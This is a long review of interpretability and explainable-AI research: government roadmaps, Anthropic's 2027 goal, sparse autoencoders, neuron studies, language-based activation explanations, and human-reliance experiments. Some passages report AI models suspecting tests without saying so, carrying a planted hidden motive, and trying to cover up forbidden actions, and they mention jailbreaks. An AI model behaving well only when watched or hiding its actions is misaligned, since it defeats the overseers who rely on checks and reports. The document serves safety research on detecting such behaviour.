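Access to the models may be a bigger constraint than money. Marge's slides show companies contributing computing power and credits for their most advanced models. Such credits usually let a researcher send inputs and receive outputs, which is enough to trace failures from outside but not to find the internal mechanism that causes a decision. Researchers on that challenge will need special access from a company, or will have to study models with public parameters and hope the findings also apply to the companies' models.

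The first round had closed by August 2026, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*. The programme's website then listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. The names of any teams that have won since then are not publicly known. Even a project that began in September 2026 would not have to show results until September 2027, so it is too early to judge any of the five challenges.

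### What researchers thought of the plan

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published its researchers' reactions when the Action Plan appeared, ten months before the AI Forge agenda. Joe O'Brien called the plan's programme on interpretability, control and robustness "great to see", but wanted it to include subjects that companies neglect, such as how AI agents interact with each other. The robustness challenges in the June 2026 agenda include one on groups of agents.

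Other researchers at the institute doubted whether the government could carry out the plan. Jenny Marron noted that agencies had lost staff and money and would have to make trade-offs. Shaun Ee and O'Brien pointed out that CAISI had no basis in law, although the White House had given it a large share of the work. The government founded the centre as the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and has renamed it twice since. NIST's current webpage, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes testing and standards as the centre's main business. These duties would make it the natural place to keep a benchmark for explanations after a 12-month project ends.

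Oscar Delaney thought the plan asked for too little openness from American AI companies, whose internal models may be ahead of anything they have released. In another criticism, Oliver Guest and O'Brien suggested that the United States and China might agree to preserve features that make AI easier to control, including models that write out their reasoning in human language. That would be an unusual goal for a roadmap, because it would protect an existing source of explanations instead of having researchers invent a new one.

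### A second agenda within five months

DARPA promised to update the agenda every six months because AI research changes so quickly, and it kept that promise. By 23 October 2026 the programme's website had a second edition, which GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* summarises. The new edition reduces the 15 challenges to nine and adds a fourth subject, AI assurance, which concerns whether people can verify difficult results and keep trusting a system as conditions change. Interpretability now has two challenges instead of five. The table matches old and new challenges by title.

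| Interpretability challenge, June 2026 | Closest challenge, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Causal methods that predict behaviour | "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability" |
| Tracing long-run failures from outside | "Establish Causal Accountability" |
| Automated explanations with checks | None |
| Explaining agents | None under interpretability |
| Evaluating AI-made science | Verifying scientific results, now under AI assurance |

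The new goal for interpretability is to help people detect a failure early enough to act, find its cause and correct it. This is narrower and easier to test than making AI understandable. An engineer can count how many failures a tool predicted, measure how early it warned of them, and check whether the proposed correction worked. Moving AI-made science to a separate subject also makes sense, because checking a result is different from understanding the system that produced it.

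The October challenge titles no longer mention explanations for ordinary users, who were the focus of DARPA's 2016 programme. The June 2026 agenda still included explanations suited to each user's job as a goal, but the October titles suit an engineer who investigates failures. Explanations for other users may still appear in the details of the new challenges, but they are no longer a separate goal.

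Frequent revision is clearly useful in a field where CRA's 20-year forecasts were out of date within a few years, but it also makes the programme harder to hold to account. A 12-month project will normally outlast the agenda it was meant to serve, and a team funded in the first round to work on automated explanations would present its results when no challenge has that title. If DARPA drops a challenge without recording whether it was solved, merged with another or abandoned, nobody will be able to tell later whether the goal was met. DARPA could prevent this by including a sentence on each withdrawn challenge in each new edition.

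## Goals for understanding the inside of large neural networks

When AI Forge asked researchers to find the mechanisms behind a model's decisions, AI companies and independent researchers had already been working on that problem for years. Government roadmaps before 2025 barely covered this work. The Energy Department's chapter had one sentence on it, and CRA's roadmap included no milestone for it. In 2025 the head of one AI company set a target date for this work, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability published their own agenda.

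### An agenda without dates

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists the field's unsolved problems. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, compiled the review for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. The 29 authors come from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from universities and from non-profit groups. According to a note at the front, the review combines their views, and individual authors may not agree with all of it.

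The review defines understanding a network as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it. The first criterion is close to CRA's prediction test. The second is less strict, because an engineer can meet it by finding and removing a fault without understanding the rest of the network.

Sharkey and colleagues sort the problems into three groups:

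- **Methods:** how to divide a network into parts, work out what each part does, and check the answer.
- **Applications:** how to use that knowledge to monitor a model, change it, predict what it will do in new situations, improve its training, or extract scientific knowledge from it.
- **Social and technical questions:** how to turn the results into policy, and what the field is ultimately for.

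None of the problems has a deadline, which is frustrating for anyone who wants to check progress. Omitting deadlines was probably honest, however. The review describes how to divide a network correctly as a central unsolved problem, and researchers cannot sensibly schedule the description of parts they have not yet identified.

### Anthropic's goal for 2027

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude developer Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

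He argued that a model's outward behaviour is poor evidence of whether it has learned to deceive people, because the behaviour may itself be deceptive. He wanted something like a brain scan that would be very likely to find tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses that let users get round a model's safeguards. He also expected that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and thought it unacceptable to deploy them without knowing how they work.

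In the same essay, Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's goal for 2027 was nearly the same, so its target date was three to eight years earlier than its chief executive's forecast.

The goal is also hard to assess. "By 2027" could mean by the first day of the year or the last. We can't tell whether a method detects "most" problems without knowing the total, and nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with a model. Thirty detected problems could be most of 40 or a small part of 1,000. Any measure of "reliably" has to include false alarms as well as misses. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves deception, and a detector catches 99 per cent of those but also flags 1 per cent of innocent ones. In a million conversations, it would catch 99 of the 100 deceptive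 ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Much of the optimism in 2025 was based on the sparse autoencoder, which researchers also used to find cyclone features in the weather model GraphCast. Early researchers had hoped to understand a network by studying its units, called neurons, one at a time, but many neurons responded to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The sparse autoencoder was meant to solve this problem.

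The usual explanation was superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across many neurons. The patterns overlap, but this causes little confusion if only a few concepts are active at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate patterns:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the activity at one layer. For each token (a word or part of a word), this is a list of numbers, *x*.
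2. Pass *x* through an encoder, which turns it into a much longer list, *f*. Each entry gives the strength of one candidate feature, and most entries should be zero.
3. Pass *f* through a decoder, which adds up the patterns of the active features to produce a reconstruction, *x̂*.
4. Adjust the encoder and decoder until the reconstruction is accurate and uses few features.
5. Read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and describe what they have in common. Another AI model usually does this, because there are millions of features.
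6. Strengthen or weaken a feature inside the original model and see whether its behaviour changes as the description predicts.

In the basic version, the encoder and decoder are

$$f=\max(0,\;W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat{x}=W_d f+b_d$$

and training minimises

$$\text{loss}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The *W*s and *b*s are the numbers that training adjusts. Each column of *W<sub>d</sub>* is one feature's pattern, held at length 1 so that training can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and enlarging the patterns. The first term of the loss penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalizes the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Some later versions drop the penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

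For example, suppose a layer has only two neurons, whose activity is (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three available patterns, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). It can reproduce the activity exactly with A at strength 3 and B at strength 4, or with C alone at strength 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for A and B together and 0.5 for C, so training favours C alone.

This preference for few features is only a proxy for what researchers want, which is features that people can understand. Sharkey and colleagues describe how an autoencoder can use fewer features in a way that makes them harder to understand. It may learn one feature for words that begin with "e" and another for "elephant", then lower its penalty by switching off the "e" feature whenever the word is "elephant". An engineer who relied on the description "begins with e" would not know that the feature misses "elephant".

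### What the features revealed and what they missed

Anthropic used the method to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Some were subtle, such as one for "genres of music that express discontent". When the researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations, which showed that the feature affected its output. In later work on a different Claude model, they traced chains of features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, that model activated a feature for Texas and then one for Austin.

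Amodei thought that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million is about 3 per cent of them. Other researchers measured how much a sparse autoencoder leaves out by replacing a model's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and then running the rest of the model. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4 that used an autoencoder with 16 million features. The altered model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power, so the reconstruction had left out much of what made GPT-4 good.

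An accurate reconstruction does not show that a sparse autoencoder has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, tested this with artificial data whose true features were known, much as Mamalakis and colleagues did for climate maps. Three of four leading designs explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

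### Google DeepMind's test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether sparse autoencoders help with a task people already care about, as they should if they find the concepts a model really uses. The task was detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by a "jailbreak", wording designed to get past a model's safeguards. The test also included harmless requests that look dangerous, such as asking how many words a harmful sentence contains.

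The rival method was a linear probe, about the simplest detector anyone could build. It computes a weighted sum of all the activity at one layer, with weights learned from labelled examples. The researchers trained each detector on 4,046 prompts and tested it on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training set.

| Detector | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts and jailbreaks |
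|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One autoencoder feature | Fails to fit | Much worse | Much worse |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Fits | Works | Distinctly worse than the probe |

The researchers had expected the opposite on the unfamiliar prompts. They reasoned that a probe with access to all of the model's activity might pick up accidental patterns in its training data, whereas a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should carry over to new cases. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did significantly worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information about harmful intent.

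The features did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. The team then cleaned the data. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a conference paper from the same year, reports that simple methods find such accidental patterns about as well. Its researchers also found no way to consistently improve a set of ordinary detectors by adding autoencoders.

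Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed that the harmful-intent test was fair. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce a much better detector than an ordinary probe, and that there had been no very strong reason to expect interpretability to help with this task. He thought interpretability was more useful when developers have no labelled examples that single out what they want to detect. Developers can collect thousands of harmful requests, for example, but they might find it very difficult to collect examples that distinguish a model telling people what it believes from one telling them what they want to hear. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that this experiment was only one of his reasons. He said that several other attempts to apply the method had failed, and that good uses should be easier to find if it were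 a major advance.

Both are partly right. The experiment provides little evidence about problems without labels, which include many of those Amodei worried about most. But it shows that a tool can produce millions of plausible features and still lack a usable one for a concept as important as harmful intent.

The team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders but didn't dismiss them. By December 2025, it had announced a broader turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring the results, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025).

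Sparse autoencoders are still used, mainly to generate ideas about what a model is doing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes them as valuable for studying safety-related behaviour but awkward to use, because even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature readings. One remedy is to average the model's activity over a whole turn of the conversation before extracting features. When a model got a number puzzle wrong, the ordinary features were mostly about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about incorrect answers to such puzzles.

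### The return to single neurons

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata challenges the reason for building sparse autoencoders, arguing that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks that he and others misread it.

He counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles". In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. He attributes the change to better tools and newer network designs.

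On this account, many of the apparently unrelated jobs a neuron does have a common history. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call its jobs a random mixture. The danger is that a determined researcher can find a connection between almost any two things, just as a forecaster can find a reason for almost any saliency map. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis and says that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity to include.

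His colleagues have since run stronger tests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activity in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron's role. Given the description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a passage about Colorado, for example, is usually easy to tell from random text. Using a description to simulate a neuron's activity token by token was harder. Where the neuron was strongly active, the simulation repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing it.

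Anthropic research fellows Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron was active for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, but added "John" to the output in both cases.

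A large model can still be hard to understand even when its individual neurons are readable. The pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off experiment on 23 open models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But larger models have so many more neurons that someone tracing how the largest model chose one word would have about twenty times as many to consider as in the smallest, however clear each one was.

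Neurons have been moderately useful as safety tools. In *Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons usually detect harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind found much the same ranking for sparse autoencoders, but neurons need no extra training. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour that researchers had trained into a model.

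### Translating activity into words

A different approach skips the parts and translates the activity as a whole. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a system built from two modified copies of the model under study. One copy receives the activity *h* from a layer and writes a short text, *z*. The other receives only the text and tries to reconstruct the activity. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average error,

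$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2$$

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. The structure is the same as in a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph of English in place of the list of features. The texts carried enough information to recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activity.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both on ordinary summaries of text, then penalised the writer for drifting too far from normal language. The explanations still contain invented details. One mentioned a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the original text. A reader can catch that kind of error by checking the original text, but can't catch a false statement about the model's reasoning that way.

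The researchers therefore looked for other evidence that the explanations were right. When Claude was writing a couplet, it planned, according to the explanation, to end on "rabbit". They changed the explanation to be about a mouse, converted it back into activity, and inserted the difference into the model. About half the time, the rhyme changed to match. Separately, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that it had decided the user was a Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated only the questions into English.

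The method's most important use so far is detecting when a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this suspicion in 16 per cent of runs of a test for destructive actions, although the model never mentioned it in writing. The figure was 26 per cent on a set of coding problems and under 1 per cent in real conversations. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test could pass every behavioural check, and reading its output would not reveal the problem.

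Anthropic also ran an audit with a known answer. Its researchers trained a model to have one hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, and asked AI auditors to find it. Auditors with the new tool, but without the data used to create the motive, succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Those without the tool succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools.

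That is a large improvement from a low starting point. If audits were independent and each succeeded 13 per cent of the time, 20 of them would have a 94 per cent chance of finding the motive at least once. But about 17 of the 20 would fail, and in a real case nobody could tell the auditors which answer was correct. The tool also takes a lot of computation, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it explains.

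### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining neural networks is no longer the main focus of Anthropic's interpretability team. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, along with some basic science.

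Lindsey gives two reasons why people need to understand what happens inside large neural networks. First, developers have relied heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Second, AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time.

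Another reason was lack of progress, as the team found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, while translating activity into text was proving workable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translation tools on models in use, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Anthropic made this announcement less than two months after Cammarata argued that the prospects for full explanation were far better than researchers had feared. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's view during talks about buying or working with Goodfire. If Cammarata is right, the networks are already divided into usable parts, and the remaining task is to work out how thousands of those parts act together, which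 could still take much longer than 18 months.

### Whether Anthropic can meet the 2027 goal

As of December 2026 the goal is not met. It is due between January and December 2027, depending on how one reads "by".

An optimist can point out that Anthropic's change of priorities brings its research closer to the goal, which is to detect problems rather than explain whole networks. The new tools have already found things that other methods missed, including cases where Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented its situation as a possible test without mentioning this in its output. Anthropic used the tools to check that model before release. Progress has also been fast. In 2023 researchers could interpret hardly any neurons in a language model, and by late 2026 AI agents could describe them automatically. More capable agents could run far more audits, and a tool that succeeds one time in eight today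 might do much better in another year.

The sceptical case is stronger because it rests on measurements of what the goal describes. In Anthropic's own published test, auditors with the best new tool missed a single, deliberately planted problem at least 85 per cent of the time. The team that built the tool advises people to look for themes in its explanations and to seek other evidence before believing them. The UK government's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring as a whole, and its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new, with limits that researchers understand poorly. Reliably detecting most problems within a year would require extraordinary progress.

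Whether the goal has been met also depends on what counts as interpretability. Linear probes detect harmful requests almost perfectly and need little enough computation to run all the time. If they count, the goal is already partly met for problems that developers can illustrate with labelled examples. Marks would exclude them, on the grounds that a classifier used only for its answers explains nothing. Probes also don't help with the problems that led Amodei to set the goal, since nobody can label examples of a kind of deception that nobody has noticed.

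Anthropic could make the goal testable by having one group plant many different faults in a set of models and another group try to find them without knowing what or how many they are. The company could then publish the share of faults found and the number of false alarms. It has run small versions of this, including one in 2025 in which several teams found a fault that colleagues had introduced. A high score would still be only indirect evidence of the ability to find faults that arise by accident in training, which may be harder to find than the ones people think to plant.

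## How to measure whether an explanation is good

Several of the roadmaps depend on a measure of explanation quality that nobody has yet supplied. The Energy Department's researchers wanted a rigorous framework for judging explanations, EASA wants applicants to ensure that their explanations are valid, and the first AI Forge agenda called for explanations that users could verify. A measure is hard to find partly because "good" has several meanings. An explanation may be faithful (it correctly describes what the model did), help a person predict what the model would do with a different input, or help people make better decisions.

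An explanation can be faithful to the model, help people predict its decisions, or help them make better decisions themselves, and it can do one of these without the others. A printout of every parameter in a large credit model is perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict a decision. The explanation "it mostly goes by income" may let a loan officer predict nine decisions out of ten, but it omits that the model also gives tenants lower scores. An officer who can predict every decision may still not know which applicants will repay, and so will approve the model's bad loans along with its good ones.

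### Does the explanation depend on the model?

A faithful explanation of a neural network should change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used this idea to test saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained image classifier's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. After each step they compared the new saliency maps with the originals. By the end the network has lost everything it learned, so a map that still looks the same can't describe what the network learned.

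"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a boot might be labelled "shirt". The network memorised more than 95 per cent of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. If an explanation method produces much the same saliency map for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map does not show how images relate to their labels.

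| Method | Effect of random weights on the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient; Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions | Changes clearly | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation; Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changes | Fail |
| Gradient multiplied by input; integrated gradients | The object's outline remains, but the pattern of positive and negative scores does not | Mixed |

The maps that failed look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects and needs no training. The outline of a bird seems a sensible reason for the answer "bird", so people who judged the maps by eye had no reason to suspect a problem. Multiplying a map by the input picture has a similar effect because the object's shape shows through.

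Passing the test proves little, since a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass. The results also depend on how the researcher randomises the weights, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). But the test takes little compute and can rule out a bad method, and researchers still use it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to the maps from a new type of image classifier.

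### What attribution scores can't reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that using a feature's attribution score to infer how a small change in that feature would affect a model's output can be no better than guessing. For example, if a lender's attribution method gives income a positive score, an applicant who earns $50,000 can't rely on that score to conclude that earning a little more would improve their credit score.

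Their main theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output for a set of comparison cases, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which is one reason people consider them reliable.

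The trouble is easiest to see in models that use only income:

| Income | Output of model A | Output of model B |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 (baseline) | 40 | 40 |
| $45,000 | 55 | 70 |
| $50,000 (the applicant) | 60 | 60 |
| $55,000 | 65 | 50 |

Completeness forces the method to give income a score of 60 − 40 = 20 in both models. A pay rise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, so the score can't show which effect it would have. Adding inputs that the model ignores doesn't fix this, because linearity leaves income's score at 20.

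The theorem applies to any rule for reading the scores, however clever. Let the rule's sensitivity be its chance of recognising a model that falls near the case, and its specificity its chance of recognising one that rises, each measured on the model that is hardest for the rule. Then

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

A coin toss scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and a perfect rule would score 2. The same limit applies to detecting whether the model responds to an input at all, as when an engineer checks whether an X-ray model has learned to use the hospital's watermark.

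The proof assumes that the input can vary around the case being explained, and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. It also assumes that the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave in any given way near that case and differently elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and explanation methods may do better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

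The sea-temperature benchmark, where the gradient was the worst method, scored each input's contribution to the output, not the effect of changing that input. A method can measure one well and be useless for the other, so the two results need not conflict.

The theorems allow several exceptions. If the model is a plain weighted sum, all the methods give the right answer. The gradient is exact for a tiny change in an input. The curves of an explainable boosting machine also avoid the problem, because they show the output at every income instead of compressing it into one score. A reader of model B's curve would see it peak at $45,000.

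Anyone who can run the model can also try an income of $55,000. Bilodeau and colleagues show that repeated trials are guaranteed to work if there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, but they can require many runs. In their example, an engineer wants to know whether changing ten pixels by 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. About 20,000 runs give a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, with no false alarms, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. They advise defining the task precisely first, then looking for a method that addresses it directly.

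### Can people predict the model?

Under CRA's definition, an explanation has to be tested with people, and the results of such tests have been discouraging. In *HIVE* (2021), participants saw explanations for four possible labels of an image and had to choose the correct label. For two of the explanation methods, they also had to say which label the model had chosen. They struggled with both tasks, although somewhat less with Grad-CAM.

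Participants did better on images that the model had classified correctly. This points to a weakness in prediction tests, because someone who recognises the bird in an image can often guess the model's answer without using the explanation. A fair test has to include plenty of the model's mistakes and a group that sees no explanation.

The same study checked whether automatic scores could replace human participants. One common score, which measures how well a heat map covers the object in the picture, had almost no correlation with people's confidence in the model's prediction. Automatic scores also had no meaningful relationship with which label people chose. These results support DARPA's decision to rely on experiments with people.

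### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

Appropriate reliance is the behaviour that should result from appropriate trust. According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), explanations have rarely produced it. Measuring it requires both the share of correct advice that people follow and the share of wrong advice that they reject.

Suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions with advice from a system that is right on 80 of them. Before seeing the advice, they would have answered 50 of those 80 correctly, and 12 of the 20 that the system gets wrong.

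| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follow correct advice | 60 of 80 (75%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Reject wrong advice | 10 of 20 (50%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Correct decisions | 70 of 100 | 77 of 100 |
| Switch from their own wrong answer to correct advice | 10 of 30 (33%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| Keep their own right answer against wrong advice | 10 of 12 (83%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |

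The explanations add seven correct decisions, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would call them a success. But people also become worse at catching the system's errors, and they would have got 80 decisions right by agreeing with everything. If the system were right only half the time, the same changes in behaviour would lower the average number of correct decisions from 62.5 to 57.5. An explanation that makes people more compliant therefore helps or harms depending on how accurate the system is.

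The last two rows are stricter measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas. They include only cases where the person and the system started with different answers and one of them was right, because someone who agreed with the system from the start may have ignored it. Researchers have not settled on one approach. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares three sets of categories in the literature. For example, a case where the person and the AI are both right from the start is appropriate reliance under one set and is excluded from another.

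Experiments have found the same pattern as the invented example. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice, raising the rate from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time, down from 40.0 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Overall reliance became slightly more appropriate, but the researchers warn against concluding that people had learned to tell good advice from bad.

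*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off. People who saw similar examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw which features had mattered, but they were somewhere between 1 and 25 per cent worse at keeping their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation.

Explanations may be more useful when they give people something to check. If an AI assistant tells a lawyer that a contract allows early termination and cites clause 14, the lawyer can read clause 14. The lawyer couldn't tell whether the answer was right from a map of the words that influenced it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the AI's explanations reported relying on it more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. This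 fits the idea that evidence encourages checking, but people who already distrusted the AI may have been more likely to look at the evidence.

### The mushroom experiments

Psychologists and computer scientists in Linz, Austria, have produced some of the best evidence that explanations can help. They studied mushroom picking because some edible species closely resemble deadly ones. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, their own account of the project, describes a fictional phone app that showed a real image classifier's top predictions for each mushroom, with the probability of each species and whether it was edible. The team made sure the classifier was sometimes wrong.

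In the first experiment, 410 people judged mushrooms online. Half received a short lesson on how the app's AI worked. Within each half, some people saw explanations of individual predictions, which combined a Grad-CAM heat map with the most similar known pictures of each suggested species. These explanations led to significantly more correct decisions, but the lesson had no significant effect.

The team repeated the comparison of explanations at an arts festival, where visitors hunted for model mushrooms in an artificial forest. Data from 328 of them confirmed that explanations improved decisions. Some of the earlier results on people's stated trust in the app did not reappear, which is a good reason to measure behaviour as well as stated trust.

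In a third experiment, *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues tested each kind of explanation separately. They divided 501 people into four groups, which saw no explanation, heat maps, similar pictures, or maps labelled with concepts. Similar pictures improved decisions most. Explanations of all kinds seemed especially effective when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong answer or trust a right one. For instance, if the app labels a mushroom a parasol but its pictures of parasols look nothing like that mushroom, the user has a reason to leave it alone.

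Humer and colleagues conclude that heat maps such as Grad-CAM may benefit users less than people expect. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, which checks whether an explanation depends on the model, so a method can pass this test and still not be the best choice for someone making a decision.

The team selected the mushrooms by hand from hundreds of candidates and made sure to include both reassuring and worrying explanations. The experiment therefore shows that a revealing explanation can prevent a mistake, but not how often an app would produce such an explanation in ordinary use.

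### Averages over many experiments

The largest reviews compare how well people and AI perform together and apart. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (one standard deviation is the typical spread of scores), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

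The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered much more. In one set of experiments with the same design, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on two different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identify birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to believe the AI. If so, it is hard for explanations to help, because people most need help judging when to rely on the AI in subjects they know least about.

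An update by the same researchers covers generative AI, such as chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers, with results up to 26 October. The pattern was the same: people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. This time, gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. But those experiments may differ from the others in many ways, and the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory.

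The cleanest way to isolate the effect of explanations is to give everyone the same kind of AI advice and explain it to only some of them. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled comparisons of this type, with 7,706 participants. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explanations would do better than about 54 per cent of people who had only the advice, where 50 per cent would mean no effect.

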